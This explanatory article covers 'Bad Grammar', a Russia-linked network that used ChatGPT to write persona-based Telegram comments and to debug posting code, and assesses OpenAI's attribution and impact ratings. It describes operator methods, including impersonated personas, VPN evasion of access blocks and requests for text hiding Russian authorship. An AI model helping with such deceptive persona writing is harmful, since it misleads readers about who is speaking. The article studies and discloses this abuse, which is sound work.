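# "Bad Grammar": a Russian influence operation on Telegram that used ChatGPT

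## Influence operations, Telegram comments and OpenAI's May 2024 report

Bad Grammar was a covert network that used language models from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, to write political comments in Russian and English for the messaging app Telegram. OpenAI linked the network to individuals from Russia, banned its accounts and exposed it on 30 May 2024 in a report on five such operations. OpenAI named the network for its habit of posting ungrammatical English.

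### Covert influence operations and comment spamming

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) opens by defining a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt "to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" "without revealing the true identity or ..." it. The definition depends mostly on concealment. It covers a paid writer who posts something true while posing as a worried grandmother in Ohio, but not a state broadcaster that argues its government's line under its own name, however slanted the argument.

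Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses a similar concept, called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which people work together through fake accounts to mislead others about their identity and purpose. Much of Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) covers a Russian network that the company removed for its conduct. None of the comments that Meta's investigators reviewed broke its content rules.

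That network practised comment spamming, as Bad Grammar later did. Comment spamming means posting comments in bulk under other people's articles or posts, from accounts that pose as unconnected members of the public. The technique is much older than generative AI. Meta traces it to 2013 and the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that paid teams of Russians to post pro-government comments on forums and the blogging site LiveJournal. The agency's targets were then domestic and included the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

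According to Cardiff University's *How a Kremlin-Linked Influence Operation is Systematically Manipulating Western Media* (2021), editors at the Guardian noticed many pro-Kremlin comments under their coverage of Ukraine in 2014. The moderators believed someone was orchestrating them. They checked when the accounts were created and when they posted, but still had no conclusive evidence of who was responsible.

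The Cardiff researchers had the same difficulty. They found signs of one operation in the reader comments of 32 media outlets in 16 countries, under 242 stories published between February and mid-April 2021. One account had changed its name 549 times and its location 69 times since June 2020. But the researchers would not claim with confidence that the Kremlin directed the activity, and they judged that some of the comments came from real readers. They also found that Russian outlets collected the pro-Kremlin comments and turned them into stories for Russian speakers about what readers of the Daily Mail or Der Spiegel supposedly thought. Comments could be used this way even if they persuaded nobody who read them in the original thread.

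The best-documented case from just before ChatGPT is Cyber Front Z, a group that Meta described in 2022. It hired people in St Petersburg to post comments supporting the invasion of Ukraine. Meta relied partly on the Russian outlet Fontanka, whose undercover reporter had got inside the office. Fontanka reported that several hundred employees earned 45,000 roubles a month, then about $440, and were told to post 200 times a day. If an employee met that quota on 22 days a month, each comment cost about ten US cents in wages. Meta removed 1,037 Instagram accounts and 45 Facebook accounts. Its automated systems had caught more than half of the fake Instagram accounts soon after they were created. Meta counted 255 accounts commenting on one post by the Finnish defence minister, of which almost 200 came from Ukraine and just over 20 belonged to Cyber Front Z.

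Most of the comments were unique, and many responded to the substance of the post above them, which Meta took as a sign of deliberate, labour-intensive effort. A language model can take over this writing, but it does not by itself get comments in front of readers, which depends a good deal on the platform's design.

### How Telegram's channels and comments work

Telegram is a messaging app that launched in 2013 and has more than a billion active users by the company's own count. Besides private chats, it offers groups, in which up to 200,000 members can write to each other, and channels, in which only administrators can post but any number of people can subscribe. Readers can comment on a channel's posts only if its owner attaches a discussion group. Each comment then appears both in a thread under the post and in the attached group, where Telegram expects administrators to keep the conversation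 civil.

Telegram orders posts differently from Facebook and X. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, 2024) explains that users see messages in groups and channels chronologically, and get posts only from channels they have chosen. No algorithm promotes popular posts to strangers. A propaganda account therefore does not need to write what a ranking system would favour, but it has to look ordinary enough for people to read it and for moderators to leave it alone.

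That description fits Telegram as it was in 2024, except that the app also shows users a list of channels similar to one they are viewing or have just joined, based on shared subscribers. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* mentions this list directly after stating that the company uses no content recommendation algorithms. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation, saw the feature as an about-face on recommendations and criticised its results in *Telegram's toxic recommendations perpetuate extremism* (2024). Bad Grammar operated before Telegram had an algorithmic feed, which the company introduced for paying subscribers in early December 2026. The feed includes posts from channels they never joined and is not in chronological order, according to Meduza's *Unsubscribing from a Telegram channel now takes two steps*.

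Moderation falls mostly to the people who run the channels. Telegram also removes material itself. It reports blocking more than 30 million groups and channels in 2026, and gives incitement to violence, child abuse material and trade in illegal goods as examples of what it acts against. Its EU guidance does not list covert political persuasion as banned conduct, and uses "spam" to mean unwanted advertising and commercial harassment. The list is illustrative, so the omission does not prove that Telegram would tolerate a covert influence network. But the company also promises in its FAQ not to block anybody "who peacefully expresses alternative opinions", and Kireev and colleagues state that it does not moderate disinformation campaigns.

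A channel's moderators can delete comments and ban accounts as they see fit, but they have little information about who is commenting. Telegram has no personal pages like Facebook's, so a moderator often sees only a nickname and whether the person is online. Some moderators use software that deletes messages by simple criteria, such as obscene words or the Greek letters that scammers like to use. These criteria don't catch a polite paragraph about corruption in Kyiv.

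Someone who wants Americans to read arguments against aid to Ukraine could open a Telegram channel or comment on an existing one. A new channel starts with no subscribers. Telegram's search shows it only to people who type something matching its name, and ranks larger channels above it. The list of similar channels doesn't help until the new channel shares subscribers with others. The operator would have to buy advertisements, persuade established channels to forward the posts, or promote the channel elsewhere. To comment, the operator needs an account with a plausible name and a channel whose subscribers already care about the subject. The comment then appears in the thread in the order it was posted, like everybody else's.

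A comment on someone else's Telegram channel has limited reach. Only subscribers who open the comments see it, newer comments soon push it out of view in a busy thread, and the channel's owner can delete it or turn off comments. Telegram also has no ranking system that could show a single comment to a much larger audience. Operators who want more exposure have to post more comments, which makes automation attractive. Bad Grammar fits this pattern, since its operators used OpenAI's models for code for automated posting as well as for the comments. But OpenAI did not report why they chose Telegram.

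### The report of 30 May 2024

OpenAI released the report with a shorter announcement, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Both cover the preceding three months, when the company acted against five operations.

| Operation | Origin, according to OpenAI | Main uses of the models | Where the material appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Individuals from Russia | Short comments; debugging code for a Telegram bot | Telegram |
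| Doppelganger | People acting for a known Russian operation | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; headlines | X, 9GAG, Facebook and the operation's websites |
| Spamouflage | A known Chinese operation | Research on social media activity; posts and articles in several languages; debugging code | X, Medium, Blogspot and other sites |
| International Union of Virtual Media | An Iranian organisation | Long articles, headlines and website tags | Mainly its own website |
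| Zero Zeno | STOIC, a commercial company in Israel | Articles, comments and invented personas | Instagram, Facebook, X and websites |

Bad Grammar was the only one of the five operations that OpenAI presented as previously unreported. Outsiders had already published work on the other four. EU DisinfoLab, Meta and Microsoft had all written about Doppelganger, for instance, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had identified part of the STOIC campaign. Readers who doubted OpenAI's account of Bad Grammar therefore had no earlier account to compare it with, as they did for Doppelganger.

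Each case study follows the same scheme, which OpenAI credits to Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. "Actor" covers who was responsible, as far as the investigators could tell. "Behaviour" covers how the operation worked, including its accounts, tools, platforms and target audiences. "Content" covers what it posted. OpenAI then rates the operation's impact, and it placed Bad Grammar at the lowest level of a six-level scale. The scheme is useful because it separates judgements that rest on different evidence, since a company can know exactly which texts its own model produced and still know very little about the person who asked for them.

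For three of the operations, OpenAI also published a table of web domains so that outside researchers could continue the search. The Bad Grammar case study has no such table, only a few screenshots of comments and the names of some channels where the network commented. This gives anyone hoping to repeat the investigation little to work with.

Social media companies had published threat reports for years, and OpenAI cited their example as a reason for publishing its own. The report's one named author, Ben Nimmo, had previously led global threat intelligence at Meta and co-authored the analysis of Cyber Front Z. Meta published a new threat report in the same week. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* compares the two reports. Meta had also found covert operations using AI-generated material, but maintained that this had not weakened its ability to disrupt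 them.

The report's announcement is dated 30 May 2024, the same day Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) appeared. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024), a web page later made for the case study, is dated 1 May, but the report cannot be that old because it contains observations made on 20 and 23 May. The earlier date probably stands only for the month. Web versions of later case studies, such as OpenAI's *Operation "Helgoland Bite"* (2025), also carry the first day of the month in which the full report came out.

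### OpenAI's usage rules and what follows a breach

OpenAI's Usage Policies prohibit using its services to deceive or mislead others, including about who or what wrote a text. In one example the report gives, users may not create content and falsely attribute it to invented authors or organisations, or impersonate real ones without consent or legal right. In the other, they may not build automated systems that pose as a real person, or that fail to tell people they are dealing with AI where this is not obvious. OpenAI did not match each of the five operations to specific rules, but it treats covert influence operations as a whole as a breach. Bad Grammar's comments, written for invented people and apparently posted by a program, conflict with both examples. This does not depend on the political opinions in them, since someone who asks ChatGPT to help phrase an argument against aid to Ukraine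 and posts it under their own name has not deceived anyone about who is speaking.

When OpenAI finds an operation of this kind, it bans the accounts involved. It also shares what it has learned with its own safety teams and gives other companies in the industry "threat indicators", which are technical traces they can use to recognise the same actor. In May 2024, it committed to publishing periodic reports.

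A ban cuts the operators off from OpenAI's models but does not affect their Telegram accounts. Removing those accounts is up to Telegram or the channel owners, and OpenAI did not disclose which companies had received its indicators or what happened to the accounts. OpenAI conceded that it does not always know how material from its models is distributed. Banned operators can also return. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts working for a Russian operation that it had exposed a year earlier and whose operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools.

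## How the operation worked, according to OpenAI

OpenAI described Bad Grammar as a pipeline for comment spamming. The operators used OpenAI's models to debug some code and then to write replies to particular Telegram posts, which they posted from a set of accounts. OpenAI could not observe every step equally well, and it described some more cautiously than others.

### Code, replies and accounts

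OpenAI knows about the code because the operators asked a model to help fix it. It describes the code as "apparently designed to automate posting on Telegram", so the purpose is an inference, but a fairly safe one. It is less clear whether the finished program ever ran, since OpenAI did not report seeing it work and somebody could have pasted the comments in by hand.

OpenAI could see the writing most clearly because the requests and answers passed through its own service. The operators asked for replies to specific posts, in Russian or English. A reply that refers to something in the post looks more like a real subscriber's reaction than a generic slogan does. Cyber Front Z had paid people to write such replies, while Bad Grammar used a model for at least part of the work.

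OpenAI had to look at Telegram itself to follow the last step. The operators "appear to have used at least a dozen Telegram accounts". OpenAI gave no total for the comments, and its full report mentions only "large quantities" of short ones. A dozen is far fewer than Cyber Front Z's thousand or so accounts, but a program can post many comments from a few accounts.

The operators also occasionally generated what look like private messages, possibly to another Telegram user. Based on the texts, OpenAI thought they were chatting with a cryptocurrency scammer.

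### Personas in English, themes in Russian

The operators had the models write the English comments as invented people from different demographic groups and from both sides of American politics. For the Russian comments, they relied more on themes and less on personas. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, but as a hypothetical example, an English prompt might ask for a retired conservative's complaint about grocery prices, and a Russian one for a comment on corruption in the Ukrainian government.

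It also did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that Russian operators could judge for themselves whether a Russian comment sounded right, but needed the model to write convincingly as an American. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, later told EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, that the network had used ChatGPT to produce "dialect-appropriate English" for its personas. His account is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

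Sometimes two or more personas commented on the same post and contradicted each other. OpenAI calls this approach "two-faced" and notes that earlier Russian operations had also posed as both sides. It suggests that the operators may have wanted to attract specific audiences or to promote division.

The tactic is weak evidence of Russian origin, because others use it too. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, 2023), which Meta published while Nimmo worked there, described 4,789 Facebook accounts in China that posed as Americans. The same accounts criticised both sides of US politics, apparently using partisan text copied from X. Meta could not tell whether the aim was to inflame the argument, build an audience or make the accounts look genuine. Any of these motives could also apply to Bad Grammar.

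### The channels and the themes

The network concentrated on a small number of channels. It mentioned @Slavyangrad, a pro-Russian channel, most often, followed by the English-language @police_frequency and @SGTNewsNetwork. In a sample of activity from February 2024, the operators asked the model for replies to these three channels twice as often as for replies to the next ten combined. OpenAI did not report the size of the sample or how many of these requests led to a published comment.

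@SGTNewsNetwork poses as a conservative American veteran, but OpenAI cites Meta's finding that it originated in Iran. In the 2023 report, Nimmo and colleagues described disabling a handful of Instagram accounts from Iran that posed as a conservative American news outlet. The brand was also active on Telegram, YouTube, Gab, Gettr and Truth Social, and it copied material from real conservatives on both sides of the Atlantic. Unusually for an Iranian operation, it occasionally criticised Iran and its allies, though it criticised the US government far more often. Meta did not say who in Iran ran it.

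People in Russia, posing as Americans, were therefore commenting on a channel run from Iran under a fake American identity. OpenAI did not say whether the Russians knew this. Nothing in its account suggests that the two operations cooperated, and the channel's disguise may have fooled the Russians too.

Subscribers to a pro-Russian channel presumably needed little persuading to oppose Ukraine's cause, so a comment there against military aid would mostly have confirmed what they already thought.

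In both languages, the comments were mainly about the war in Ukraine, politics in Moldova and the Baltic states, and US politics. Russian comments typically accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption, of lacking popular support and of betraying their own people to Western "interference". English comments typically discussed immigration, economic hardship or the day's news, and often used these topics to argue that the United States should not support Ukraine, which let the operators bring up Ukraine under posts about other subjects.

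After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024, for which Russia detained four Tajik nationals, the network began using a new cluster of Telegram accounts focused on Tajikistan. Their comments called for calm, unity between Tajiks and Russians, and respect for Russian law, whereas the network had taken opposing sides in its American comments. The operators took up the new subject in at most about two months, the time between the attack and OpenAI's report.

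### The refusal message and the ungrammatical English

One comment posted on Telegram revealed the method because it was a refusal from the model. The operators had asked for a text in the voice of Ethan Goldstein, an invented 57-year-old Jewish man. Quartz quoted the beginning of the refusal when it covered the report. After offering to help with "the desired comment", the model wrote "I cannot immerse myself in the role", citing the importance of "authenticity and respect".

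A different version appears in the EUvsDisinfo interview, where the model's reply was that it can't give a comment in Goldstein's voice. Nimmo introduced it with "words to the effect of", so it is a paraphrase, although the page formats it as a quotation.

The refusal repeats details of the request, so it is the closest thing to a published prompt from this operation. At least one of the English requests evidently specified a name, an age and a Jewish identity. Nimmo pointed out that posting the refusal exposed the use of AI, the lack of proofreading and the attempted impersonation. The mistake is also consistent with automated posting, since a person pasting the text would probably have noticed that it was a refusal, although a bored employee with a quota to meet might have missed it.

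The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* lists the episode among cases in which OpenAI's software stopped operators from getting what they wanted, while OpenAI classifies it as human error. The model refused to write the Goldstein comment, but it wrote many others in the voices of invented Americans. OpenAI refers to "refusal messages" in the plural but doesn't say how often its models refused this network's requests.

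OpenAI named the network Bad Grammar because it repeatedly posted ungrammatical English, yet OpenAI wrote in its announcement that all five operations had used its models to produce text with fewer language errors than the human operators could have managed alone. In the full report, OpenAI qualifies this claim by distinguishing operations that seemed to want better language from those more interested in quantity, and it gives Bad Grammar as an example of the second kind. That still does not explain the errors, because a model normally writes grammatical English no matter how many comments a user requests.

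The most likely explanation is that people wrote the faulty comments themselves. None of the five operations relied on AI alone, and Nimmo described them as "mixing the two" in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and* (2024). For example, OpenAI said that some X accounts run by Spamouflage, the Chinese operation, alternated between comments from OpenAI's models and posts that seemed to come from humans writing in a foreign language.

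Bad Grammar's accounts may have done the same, but OpenAI did not show that they had, or identify which posts contained the errors. The operators could also have introduced errors when editing correct sentences. Or they could have asked for rough, colloquial English to suit a persona, in which case some of the bad grammar would have been deliberate.

### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's best evidence is that comments on public Telegram channels match text its models wrote for the banned accounts. Its screenshots show the same Telegram accounts posting matching comments repeatedly. One short match might be a coincidence, but a series of them from the same account is very unlikely to be.

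Matching comments to a model's output is a better method than judging them by their opinions. Nimmo and his Meta colleagues warned in 2023 that content alone cannot show whether an account belongs to an influence operation, because such operations copy the views of real partisans. Investigators who rely on content risk calling a sincere person a bot. Matching avoids most of that risk because it does not depend on what the comment argues.

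Matching can still miss some comments and accounts. OpenAI has no record of comments that the operators wrote by hand or with another company's model, so it could connect those to the network only through the accounts that posted them. Accounts that never posted a matching text could escape notice. Nimmo told reporters that other groups might also be using OpenAI's tools without the company's knowledge, according to De Vynck in *OpenAI finds Russians, Chinese used its tech for propaganda campaigns*.

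The evidence about who was responsible is much thinner. OpenAI "linked this activity to individuals from Russia" but named no person, organisation or state body. It did not say how confident it was or what the link was based on. But in the Doppelganger case, it attributed the activity to people acting for a known operation, which the US Treasury has connected to the Kremlin.

The themes suit the Russian government, especially the appeals to Tajiks to respect Russian law. But a contractor, a private company or a group of enthusiasts could have written the same things. The Israeli case in the same report involved a commercial firm.

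OpenAI reported no government link for Bad Grammar, but some coverage made this unclear. The Record opened its story by mentioning actors linked to the governments of Russia, China and Iran, and readers could easily have assumed that these included Bad Grammar.

News stories that week added Nimmo's remarks and the text of the refusal, but none described a separate investigation of the accounts. No outside team appears to have confirmed or extended OpenAI's findings since.

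In other cases, outside researchers have had more information to work with. Meta's investigators named 90 X accounts linked to the networks in their November 2023 report, and researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory looked them up. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that five were still active in late April 2024. The researchers found another 21 accounts that seemed to belong to one of the Chinese networks. They also compared the audiences of Military Wave, a Russian media brand, which had 54 followers on X and 31,230 subscribers on Telegram.

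Anyone who wanted to do the same for Bad Grammar would have to search old comment threads for the accounts, because OpenAI did not list them. The Telegram comments were public, so OpenAI could have named the accounts without revealing any prompts. It did not explain why it left the names out, though it may have wanted to keep the operators from learning which accounts it had found.

### The case for routine disclosure

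A similar shortage of material is the main complaint in *Propagandists are using AI too*, an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review (Goldstein and DiResta, 2024). Josh Goldstein studied AI and influence operations at Georgetown University, and Renée DiResta was research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory. They welcomed OpenAI's report and argued that such reporting, together with data sharing, should become the norm across the industry.

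They argue, as outsiders, that the public can learn only so much from a company's description of an operation it has removed, and should not simply take powerful companies at their word. If researchers get the underlying data, they can confirm or refute the company's claims.

Goldstein and DiResta saw OpenAI's summaries and selected examples as a start, and wanted the company to show researchers in more detail what the operators did and wrote. Independent databases of AI misuse exist, but misuse is often hard to detect from outside. Social media companies had shared similar material before. Twitter regularly released sets of posts from state-linked accounts until Elon Musk bought it. Meta had shared data with outside partners before removing a network, and later gave researchers access to material from networks it had removed.

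Twitter released posts that its users had already published, whereas much of what OpenAI holds is private conversation with a chatbot. If OpenAI banned someone by mistake, releasing their prompts would seriously invade their privacy. That is a good reason to restrict access to prompts, perhaps to vetted researchers, but a much weaker reason to withhold a list of accounts that had been posting in public.

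Goldstein also advised policymakers and the public, who were worried about AI and that year's elections, not to "over-index" on the report, or draw too much from it, in GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. That advice seems right, because the report covers only five operations that one company found among its own users.

### Russian dependence on American models

In *Embarrassingly for the Kremlin, Russian AI Isn’t Good Enough for Its Own*, an opinion piece in the Moscow Times, Ben Dubow (2024) argued that the campaigns' reliance on an American model was more humiliating for Russia than their poor results. Russian leaders had been describing Western AI as a threat to the country's values, and Russian companies had built their own chatbots, yet Russian operatives turned to ChatGPT when they needed good text in Russian.

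Dubow supported this by comparing models. The Russian bank Sber had released a version of its chatbot GigaChat that performed about as well in Russian as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was by then over a year old. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers from two models, the newer GPT-4o beat its predecessor in Russian 81% of the time. Models from two Chinese companies also ranked above GPT-3.5. Dubow concluded that Russians would almost certainly use American models or, in the best case for Moscow, Chinese ones.

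The quality gap may well have been real, but Bad Grammar is weak evidence for it. Dubow's phrase "semi-official government purposes" goes further than OpenAI's attribution. The operators also wanted English comments and help with code, so they may not have chosen ChatGPT mainly for the quality of its Russian. They even published ChatGPT's refusal messages, so it is not clear that they chose their tools carefully.

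Later events give some support to a modest version of the argument. In August 2026, OpenAI described another Russia-linked operation, in which one operator used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). The people behind it evidently thought ChatGPT was worth the trouble, since they used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on access from Russia. They also asked for text without linguistic signs of a Russian author, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

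It is impossible to tell from OpenAI's reports how typical such people are, because the company can observe only those who use its own models. Even if most Russian operations used Russian models such as GigaChat, OpenAI would find only the ones that used ChatGPT.

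## How OpenAI judged the operation's reach

OpenAI judged Bad Grammar's reach by how other Telegram users responded to its comments, and hardly any responded. OpenAI chose the name partly because of the network's "struggle to build an audience".

### Likes, replies and silent readers

OpenAI said that very few of the comments received any likes or replies. They were usually a minority of the replies under a post, so the network did not drown out other views. OpenAI described only one conversation with an outsider, an apparent chat with a cryptocurrency scammer, which is little evidence of influence over public opinion.

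OpenAI published no numbers for these findings. If 2% of the network's comments got a reaction, that would be ten comments out of 500 or 400 out of 20,000. Both are "very few" of the total, but the second would mean much more contact with real people. "Minority" is just as vague, since it could mean two comments out of 50 or 20. OpenAI has been more specific about other operations. For Stop News, a Russian operation that returned after a ban, it reported that the main X account had 172 followers in August 2025 and that no post had more than four retweets.

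It also did not compare Bad Grammar's comments with genuine ones in the same threads. Many genuine comments get no reaction, so a low reaction rate does not show that readers recognized the network as fake or disliked what it wrote.

Likes and replies also leave out everyone who reads without responding. A subscriber who scrolls past six comments calling the president of Moldova corrupt might conclude that this is a common view, and likes and replies wouldn't show it. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article about two later Chinese campaigns, Derek Johnson called engagement by third parties an "imperfect but important indicator" of impact. That seems fair here too, since the lack of reactions makes a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

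### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the network on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised while he was director of investigations at Graphika. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published his paper *The Breakout Scale* in 2020. The scale tracks how far an operation has spread between platforms, between communities and into the media and politics. Brookings presented it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, which is practical because investigators can rarely survey the readers of a Telegram thread. But a rating measures spread, and an operation could spread widely without changing anyone's mind.

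The table applies the six categories to Bad Grammar, using what OpenAI reported.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Bad Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It spreads within one community on one platform | OpenAI found its comments only on Telegram |
| 2 | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one | No reported activity elsewhere, and no sign of comments spreading between communities |
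| 3 | It spreads in several communities on several platforms | Only one platform |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | No reported case |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it | No reported case |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | No reported case |

Quartz quoted one of the network's comments, the refusal message about Ethan Goldstein, but only after OpenAI had exposed the operation. This would not count on the scale, which OpenAI says concerns media that quote an operation uncritically.

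Bad Grammar fits Category 1, the lowest category, better than Category 2. It commented on a pro-Russian channel and on one that posed as a conservative American veteran, and it later set up accounts focused on Tajikistan. These are arguably several communities on one platform, which could mean Category 2. But the operators put the comments there themselves, which is different from spreading, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone outside the network significantly amplified them.

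None of the five operations in the May 2024 report scored above Category 2, which OpenAI summarised as activity on multiple platforms without a breakout to authentic audiences. OpenAI also said that none of the five had attracted authentic engagement, so the difference between Category 1 and Category 2 in that report depends on the number of platforms. Zero Zeno, the Israeli operation, used several platforms, and OpenAI chose its nickname partly to reflect its low engagement. Bad Grammar could have moved up a category by posting its comments on X as well, even if users there had also ignored them.

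Two Chinese campaigns from 2026 illustrate the same point, although the record of their ratings is incomplete. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one campaign that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and another that attacked American tariffs. Neither seemed to gain much authentic engagement. The report gives only one rating, Category 1, at the end of the tariff case. OpenAI's separate web page on the data-centre case, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), gives none. Johnson wrote in CyberScoop that OpenAI had rated the two campaigns 1 and 2. If so, the data-centre campaign was rated Category 2, which would make sense because its operators posted on several platforms.

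Operations in the same category can also have very different audiences. OpenAI put an operation it called Vague Focus at the low end of Category 2, for activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked it up. One of its X accounts had 17,000 followers, but OpenAI thought it was probably an old account that somebody had taken over. Stop News, also in Category 2, had about 255,000 views on 50 YouTube videos. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared those videos or that the media had cited them, so the views did not raise the rating.

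### Who applies the scale

Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now OpenAI's principal investigator and works on the team that uses it. He presumably knows better than anyone what the categories mean, but no outsider has rated Bad Grammar, and OpenAI benefits if the public believes that its models gave propagandists little help.

OpenAI has corrected at least one of its assessments. In October 2024, it placed Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation appeared to have "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the sites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. A year later, OpenAI concluded that Category 2 was more appropriate.

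This correction lowered the rating because OpenAI had originally overstated that operation's success. The correction depended on outsiders independently examining the websites, and nobody seems to have done the same with Bad Grammar's accounts.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others. Bad Grammar may not have been trying to go viral, since a comment in a Telegram thread has little chance of doing so. Its operators could have been content to make a few channels look more hostile to Ukraine, or to supply comments for Russian outlets to quote as foreign public opinion, as in the campaign that Cardiff University studied. OpenAI reported no sign that Russian outlets did this, but it did not say whether it had looked.

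### Distribution or text

OpenAI attributes Bad Grammar's poor results to its weak means of getting attention for its comments, even though its method of writing them was new. OpenAI makes the same argument about all five operations, saying that material needs a distribution system to reach an audience and competes with everything that real people post. The operators produced more text with AI, but there was no sign that the extra volume brought more engagement. Nimmo told Michigan Public that operators will struggle if they cannot get their material in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

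This is plausible for Bad Grammar, but OpenAI's evidence does not establish it. The network had some distribution because it commented on channels that already had subscribers. Its text had obvious faults, including bad grammar and refusal messages. Readers might not have responded because they never saw the comments, because the comments were poor, or because they already agreed and had nothing to add. One network with weak text and weak distribution can't show which of these mattered most.

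Experiments can isolate the effect of a text by making sure that people read it. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, published in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2024, Josh Goldstein, Jason Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write articles making the same claims. In their survey of 8,221 American adults, 24.4% of those who had read no article on a claim agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. In *Generative Propaganda*, published in the same journal in 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a real news site with ties to Russia that had started using AI. The site published more articles after the change, and in a survey experiment they were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

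These results partly support OpenAI's view by suggesting that AI-written propaganda can persuade people who read it. But the participants read whole articles because researchers asked them to. A two-sentence comment in a busy thread gives a reader much less information, and its effect could be far smaller.

### What carried later operations further

OpenAI has since rated several operations higher than Bad Grammar, and how they reached people is another way to test its explanation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one of them, the Russian operation behind the Telegram channel Lahme Ente. Its main project was the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. The site also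 published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia.

OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Bad Grammar's social media posts typically got few views, but the Telegram channels it used generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. As far as is known, these channels all belonged to other people. Some of their followers may not have read the posts, or even been real people. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also described the operation's reach as modest, and found the institution that the operators had built more notable.

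The widest-reaching operation so far is Dark Clark, as OpenAI named it, which was run from Russia and targeted Latin America. OpenAI exposed it on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI considered this its widest-reaching case because a political figure had responded in public.

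That response came through a chain of people who apparently did not know they were helping a Russian operation. The operators told their superiors that they had written to schools in Lima, Peru, posing as the regional education authority. They instructed the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

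The same operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to relations between India and Latin America. They used the invented name Mia Clark to hire salaried local researchers. Lautman notes that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the evidence suggested the staff worked in good faith and did not know who employed them. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

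Dark Clark's rating does little to show what ChatGPT added. The operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not assume their claims of success were true, though it did find matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

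The operators of an Iranian operation in the same report used ChatGPT for both articles and comments, which allows a closer comparison. They pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to editors under seven invented names, and got almost 100 of them published or syndicated. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. An earlier Chinese operation called Sponsored Discontent had similar results. Its posts about the dissident Cai Xia got minimal engagement, but its articles appeared in Latin American media, perhaps because the operators had paid for them. OpenAI rated that operation Category 4.

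In both cases, operators with access to the same models did better with articles in established outlets than with posts from fake accounts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees this pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed. The ratings support this pattern less strongly than they appear to, because an operation can reach Category 4 by getting into the mainstream media, even if few people read the result. OpenAI could not determine how many people engaged with the Chinese operation's articles. One of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can publish without an editor reviewing the post first.

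Some evidence does not depend on the scale. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, and the Polish politician reacted publicly to the Bandera story. OpenAI's explanation holds up fairly well. The operations that spread furthest gained an audience and some credibility through schools, journalists or researchers, while Bad Grammar's comments came from strangers with nobody to vouch for them.

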